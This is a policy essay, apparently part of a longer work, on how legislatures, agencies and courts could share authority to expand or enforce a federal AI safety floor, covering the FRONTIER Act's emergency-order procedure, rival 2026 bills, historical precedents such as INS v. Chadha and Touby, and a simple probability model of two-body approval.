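A sunset clause makes a law or a power expire unless legislators renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in September 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. A sunset would be a bad idea for a whole safety floor, since opponents could abolish it just by blocking renewal. Sunsets are better suited to additions to the floor. Suppose an official could add a new danger for one year, and it would then lapse unless both chambers confirmed it. Congress would probably confirm the hospital model and let election misinformation lapse. However, the contested addition would still apply for a year, which might include an election.

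A legislative veto lets one or both chambers cancel an official's decision without the president's signature. Congress wrote such vetoes into nearly 200 statutory provisions before *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. In December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled six of 340 such suspensions, including Chadha's, without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that such a cancellation is a legislative act, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it.

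The ruling shifted power to presidents. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared in order to build a border wall. Before *Chadha* this would have been enough, but Trump vetoed the resolution and his opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. But the facts of the case also give a reason not to let legislators apply a safety floor to individual models. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the House had in effect acted as a court, without the rules that protect people in court. A chamber that voted on whether one company's model was safe would be doing much the same.

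The EU still has a kind of legislative veto. When the Commission changes the computing threshold, the European Parliament or the member states' governments can normally block the change within three months.

The American substitute is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. Congress can reject a rule by passing a resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president can veto the resolution, so the act rarely cancels rules issued by a sitting president's own officials. Before 2025, Congress used it to cancel 20 rules, mostly those of the previous president within months of a change of party in the White House.

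Congress can reject agency rules under the Congressional Review Act. This could undo a partisan expansion of the safety floor, but it could equally weaken the floor. The effect lasts because an agency may not reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form without a new law. In 2001 Congress rejected an OSHA rule on repetitive strain injuries, and the agency has never issued another. The act does not cover orders aimed at a particular company, such as Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

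| Tool | What happens if Congress does nothing | Who can stop a partisan addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset on additions | The addition lapses | Either chamber, by not voting |
| Legislative veto, before 1983 | The addition stands | One or both chambers, depending on the statute |
| Congressional Review Act | The addition stands | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
| Approval in advance | The addition never takes effect | Either chamber, by not voting |

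Approval in advance would be constitutional, because the official would only propose a law that Congress and the president then enact. The House has several times passed a bill, the REINS Act, that would require such approval for all major federal rules, but the Senate has not passed it. Approving thousands of technical rules this way would probably paralyse the government, but the burden would be small for a list of harms that should change perhaps once in several years.

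### Experts who work for the legislature

Legislators who want to set thresholds and judge officials' proposals need technical advice, preferably from people the president does not control. Congress already has a model in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director to a four-year term, and either chamber can dismiss the director.

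Despite this seemingly weak protection, the CBO has repeatedly embarrassed the party that chose its director. In 1994 it reported that Bill Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit, though Clinton had promised a reduction and Democrats controlled Congress. In 2017, under a director whom Republicans had picked, it estimated that their health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. Neither director lost the job over these estimates. The CBO makes no policy recommendations, and it publishes figures that others can later compare with the results. An AI office could easily avoid making recommendations too, but its forecasts would be hard to check because catastrophes are so rare.

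The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a job closer to AI safety. From 1974 it advised Congress on subjects from nuclear weapons to genetic engineering and wrote about 750 reports. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. This balance made partisan reports unlikely but did not protect the office. Some conservatives had resented it since 1984, when it published a paper very doubtful about Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut its budget of about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics fairly complained that its reports often took more than a year and sometimes arrived after the vote, which would be a serious defect in an adviser on AI.

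*Trump v. Slaughter* appears not to affect such offices. The Congressional Research Service quotes the majority's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An office that tested models and reported to Congress would not be doing that. It could not make binding safety determinations, however, because that would be an exercise of executive power, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove.

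Who appoints the head of a legislative agency also matters. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whose institution mainly serves legislators. He could claim that power because presidents appoint the librarian, but they have no role in appointing the CBO's director.

An AI office modeled on the CBO could advise Congress each year on the computing threshold, a job that California gave to its Department of Technology. It could also review the list of harms, which California's officials may not do. It would need the private verifiers' full reports to be useful, since the redacted public versions may leave out the most important test results. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen that office by funding it.

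## Dividing the decision among several bodies

A legislative office can test AI models and publish the results, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. An official who can stop the release may judge the test results poorly or have political reasons to misread them. Legislators can therefore split the authority to interpret safety floors, so that one body establishes the facts, another gives the order and a third can cancel it.

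### How American drug law divides authority

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 works from a list, as a safety floor would. Congress wrote the first lists of restricted drugs itself and let the Attorney General, a law-enforcement official, add to them. Before adding a drug permanently, the Attorney General must ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation, and may not add the drug if the secretary recommends against controlling it.

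The evaluation can take years, so the Attorney General may also list a drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard. The listing expires after two years but can be extended once, for a year. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that this gave the Attorney General too much of Congress's lawmaking power.

In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used the temporary power to list a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals, including many that nobody had tested. Congress extended the listing several times and made it permanent in July 2025, after the Senate approved it by 84 votes to 16. This took more than seven years even though most members of Congress agreed, and a temporary addition to a safety floor might wait as long for confirmation.

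An expiry date is a weak check if the official can easily renew the order. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it for more than four decades. Requiring fresh findings makes renewal harder, especially if someone other than the official has to supply them.

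Requiring officials to publish their reasons for rejecting expert advice helps even when the experts have no veto. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot ground a plane. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. When the board recommends a change, the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply and must explain any refusal. Written reasons also give a court something to review.

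Another option is to make the floor easier to narrow than to widen. The argument is that partisan expansion is hard to undo once officials have a new power, so additions should need more agreement than removals. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets officials raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising the $5 billion revenue threshold could free some developers from having to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO).

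One lenient administration could raise the thresholds, and the bill gives the next one no clear power to lower them again. After several changes of government, the floor might protect much less than Congress intended, without any vote to weaken it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives combines most of these devices. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure runs as follows:

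1. An IVO that finds such a risk in one of the largest developers' models must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
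3. Within three days, the Secretary must send the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must show the developer the information it relied on, and it has to prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
5. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding that the risk exists, with the facts and the main reasons.
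6. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to 90 more days, needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.
7. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer must ask for a hearing by 11 March, and the Secretary must then decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July. If the developer sued immediately, the court would have until 25 April to set a schedule, and the model would stay suspended unless the judge ruled otherwise.

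Every order would have to describe the dangerous conduct with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would also have to include the steps for doing so. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions. Anthropic's main complaint about Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter was that it contained no such details.

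### What could restrain the Secretary

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making a determination, but the bill states that orders do not require the Under Secretary's agreement. In drug law, the health secretary can block a permanent listing. Requiring the Under Secretary's agreement would not change much, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office.

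Congress could instead require the agreement of an official in another department. This would not stop a determined president, who can dismiss both officials. But the president would have to pressure two departments, and the second might leave a record of its objections.

The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question. A Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any. Removing this condition might leave officials unable to stop a dangerous model, because experts may have no agreed way to make the finding the law would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on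 methods that nobody has developed. It would be sensible to require experts to publish the tests they did run, with the uncertainty in the results.

Even the word "imminent" restrains the Secretary less than one might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a catastrophic risk that exists today even if the catastrophe itself is unlikely to happen for ten years. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but only after a final order.

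No court may review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire without issuing a final order, a court might never decide whether it was within the statute. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time in this industry. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could end before any judge considered whether the risk was real.

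Suppose a Secretary adopted proposal (a) and suspended a model in the last week of September because it might spread false reports about an election. The legal argument would be weak, since the bill's list of routes doesn't cover misinformation. But the suspension could last past an early-November election before a court had the power to rule on that argument. The public might not see the order either, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The main protection would be the committees in Congress, which would have a copy.

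The exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer might accept the law but argue that the Secretary used it to punish the company's speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon. Judges would probably hear that claim too, because since *Webster v. Doe* (1988) they have required very clear language before reading a statute to exclude constitutional claims. A developer that argued only that an official had read the word "catastrophic" too broadly would have to wait.

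A developer cannot safely test an order by disobeying it. It could owe $10 million a day for a violation, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Under the bill, nobody may re-examine a final order's validity in an enforcement case. In *Touby*, by contrast, the defendants could challenge the temporary drug listing at their criminal trial, and Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that this was essential to his vote.

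There is a good argument for some delay in court review. A judge who suspended a justified order on the first day could let someone use a model to help release a pathogen, and no later ruling would undo that. Congress could avoid this danger and still reduce the risk of abuse by letting the court rule within, say, ten days on whether the alleged harm is on the statute's list. Judges could answer this question of law without testing the model.

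### A Secretary who does nothing

Most of section 8 applies only when the Secretary acts. The Secretary must consider an IVO's referral, but the section doesn't require a reply. Twice-yearly reports to Congress would have to cover orders, hearings and court cases, but the section doesn't mention referrals that the Secretary ignored. State attorneys general can opt in to receive IVOs' reports and referrals, so an ignored warning might still become known, but they could not issue the emergency order themselves.

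*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill for letting the government learn about many events but act only on large ones. Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control, require no harm. The emergency power, however, applies only if the Secretary finds a catastrophic risk. This difference is partly justified, because letting officials collect information about a borderline case is much less dangerous than letting them ban the model.

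Copying the rule on crash investigations would be a better remedy for inaction. The Secretary would have a week to answer each referral and would have to publish the reasons for any refusal to act. The Secretary could still refuse, but voters would know who had dismissed the warning if the danger turned out to be real.

### Whether section 8 could bind the president

Under the bill, federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the procedure in section 8. Any action taken outside that procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. This limit is probably the section's strongest protection against a repeat of June 2026.

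A president might reply that Congress cannot limit the constitutional power to protect the country. The closest precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. A president who ignored Section 8 would be in that position.

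Officials would find it easier to avoid the clause than to defy it, because it covers only restrictions based at least in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could give a different reason, such as the ordinary export rules or a supplier's reliability, and argue that section 8 did not apply. A judge could compare the stated reason with what officials said and did, as Rita Lin did in the Pentagon case. If this showed that officials were in fact worried about a catastrophe, the order would be unenforceable.

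### The rival federal plans

By November 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic had proposed several other ways to divide power. The plans are more alike in the dangers they address than in who would judge those dangers.

According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the sponsors' revision of the FRONTIER Act would guarantee IVOs embedded access to developers, create an Office of AI Security, and add penalties for near misses. Embedded verifiers could notice a problem before a company chose to report it. They might also come to share the company's views, which is another reason to assign them by lottery for fixed terms.

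On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes outside checks on developers, due process, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. The announcement does not name who would hold the emergency power. Bureau of AI objects that applying the quoted phrase requires judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough.

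Senate Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court.

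The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests may matter more than the power to block a model, because an official who never receives a worrying test result has little reason to use that power. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations called for binding government standards and independent audits of the models. These demands have some support on both the left and the right, as the signatories included the left-leaning Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

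The newer Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe would go further and require approval before release. If officials do nothing, an approval rule protects better than a power to block, but a government could use an approval rule to delay its opponents' models without giving a reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) lists it among several bipartisan safety bills from that month. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and a company that refused could owe up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the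 department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The bill therefore divides the decision very little, because one department would settle both the scope of the rule and its application.

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and only if the model risked more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators registered with the department would assess developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics object that the draft lets technology companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Their worry about who proposes the threshold is fair, but the draft's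 figures are close to those in laws that elected legislators passed in California, New York and Illinois.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for political discretion than case-by-case approval, although someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger". David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates.

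| Plan | Who could stop a model | Who would supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | IVOs for the largest developers, and the department |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No reported change | IVOs with embedded access |
| SAFE AI Act outline | An official whom the announcement does not name | Developers' incident reports and outside reviewers |
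| Senate draft, September | The federal government, to an extent still under negotiation | In dispute |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An agency within Homeland Security would define the covered incidents |
| Anthropic's draft, October | The Commerce Department | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay |
| Amodei's proposals, November | The government, which could block risky training | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies |

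Every plan that names a decision-maker gives the decision to a department whose head the president can dismiss. None of these plans requires a second political body to agree before the government stops a model. They mostly assign the evidence and the decision to different bodies, and some also give a court a role. This may work well against honest errors, which good evidence can correct, but a partisan official could ignore the evidence until a court intervened.

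### A model with two bodies

Suppose two bodies must both approve any change to the floor, and each has a 30% chance of approving a partisan expansion. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If one party controls both and they always decide alike, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single body.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If each body approves with probability p, both approve with probability

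p² + rp(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the result is 19.5%.

The second body also blocks good changes. If each body independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a needed update, 36% of such updates fail (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

| Arrangement | Partisan expansions that succeed | Needed updates that fail |
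|---|---|---|
| One body | 30% | 20% |
| Two bodies, one party controls both | 30% | 20% |
| Two independent bodies | 9% | 36% |
| Three independent bodies | 2.7% | 48.8% |

Adding a second independent body prevents 21 of every 100 attempted partisan expansions, but it also blocks 16 more of every 100 needed updates. If attempted expansions and needed updates are equally common, the second body is worth adding unless a blocked update is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a partisan expansion. A third body is worth adding only if a blocked update is less than half as bad as a partisan expansion.

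A plain double veto is a poor rule for urgent dangers, because a failed update might leave a route to mass death open, which is probably far more than 1.3 times as bad as a partisan expansion that a later government can reverse. Temporary orders reduce this problem. If one body can act at once and the second decides whether the change should last, 80% of needed updates take effect immediately, and attempted partisan expansions still have only a 9% chance of becoming permanent. The drawback is that 30% of attempted expansions take effect for a short time, which could include an election campaign.

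The correlation between the two bodies' decisions is the hardest number to estimate. If the bodies are the president and Congress, it depends on elections. One party has held the presidency and both chambers for roughly a third of the time since 1969. If the two bodies always agree in those years and decide independently in the others, the average chance of a successful expansion is about 16%. But a party that wants an expansion will wait until it controls both bodies, so the chance would be closer to 30%.

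Courts are less closely tied to the current government, but they may defer to it. If judges upheld 70% of the partisan expansions that reached them, the two bodies together would approve 21%. Officials can also become careless if they expect a court to correct their mistakes. The model omits this effect, so it probably overstates the benefits of dividing the decision.

### The three proposals under each interpreter

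The next comparison starts from the House bill's list of harms and supposes that the party holding the presidency and a narrow majority in Congress wants proposals (a) and (b). Each row gives one body the final say, except the last, which describes a divided arrangement with these rules:

- Adding a harm to the list permanently, or removing one, takes two-thirds of both chambers.
- An official may add a new danger for 90 days, but only after a technical body in another department publishes a finding that a model could cause mass death or injury that way.
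- The temporary power does not extend to the political content of a model's answers.
- A court can review a temporary addition from the first day, and it decides for itself what the law means.

| Who decides | (a) Election misinformation | (b) Political bias | (c) Faulty hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | Could get in, because the president can replace a head who refuses | Could get in, for the same reason | Gets in quickly, but the agency oversteps the list |
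| Standards body or private verifiers | Could get in as a test for manipulation | Could get in if the members share a political outlook or the government licenses those who do | Testers may find the fault early, but a new standard could take years |
| Constitutional court | Probably stays out, because it is not on the list and restricts speech | Probably stays out on free-speech grounds | Probably stays out too, because judges should not add a route that the list omits |
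| Legislature, simple majority | Gets in if the majority holds together | Gets in if the majority holds together | Gets in, perhaps after a long delay |
| Divided arrangement | Stays out, because the temporary power excludes it and the other party can block a permanent change | Stays out, for the same reasons | Gets in for 90 days, then lapses unless both parties confirm it |

In the legislature's row, a court could still strike down (a) or (b) under the First Amendment, unless the legislature also had the final say on whether they are constitutional. The court's row assumes that no party has captured the court.

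The outcome in the last row depends largely on the exclusion of political content. Without it, the technical body might honestly find that false reports of a stolen vote could lead to more than 50 deaths, and an official could then add misinformation to the safety floor just before an election. A judge can apply the exclusion without predicting whether violence will follow. But it would also keep out a few serious cases, such as a model that deliberately incited a massacre through political messages. For those cases, officials would have to rely on ordinary criminal law or ask Congress to act.

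The hospital model is the harder test because ninety days may be too short for Congress, which took more than seven years over the fentanyl chemicals. If an official could renew the temporary addition by making a fresh finding, hospitals would stay protected while legislators argued, but the official could also keep a doubtful addition in force indefinitely. One compromise would allow a single renewal and guarantee a vote in both chambers before the renewal expired, so that no committee could let the protection lapse by keeping it off the agenda.

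An ordinary statute could create most of this arrangement, and *Touby* suggests that the temporary power would be constitutional. The two-thirds rule would need a constitutional amendment, and a party as dominant as Fidesz was in Hungary could still satisfy it alone.
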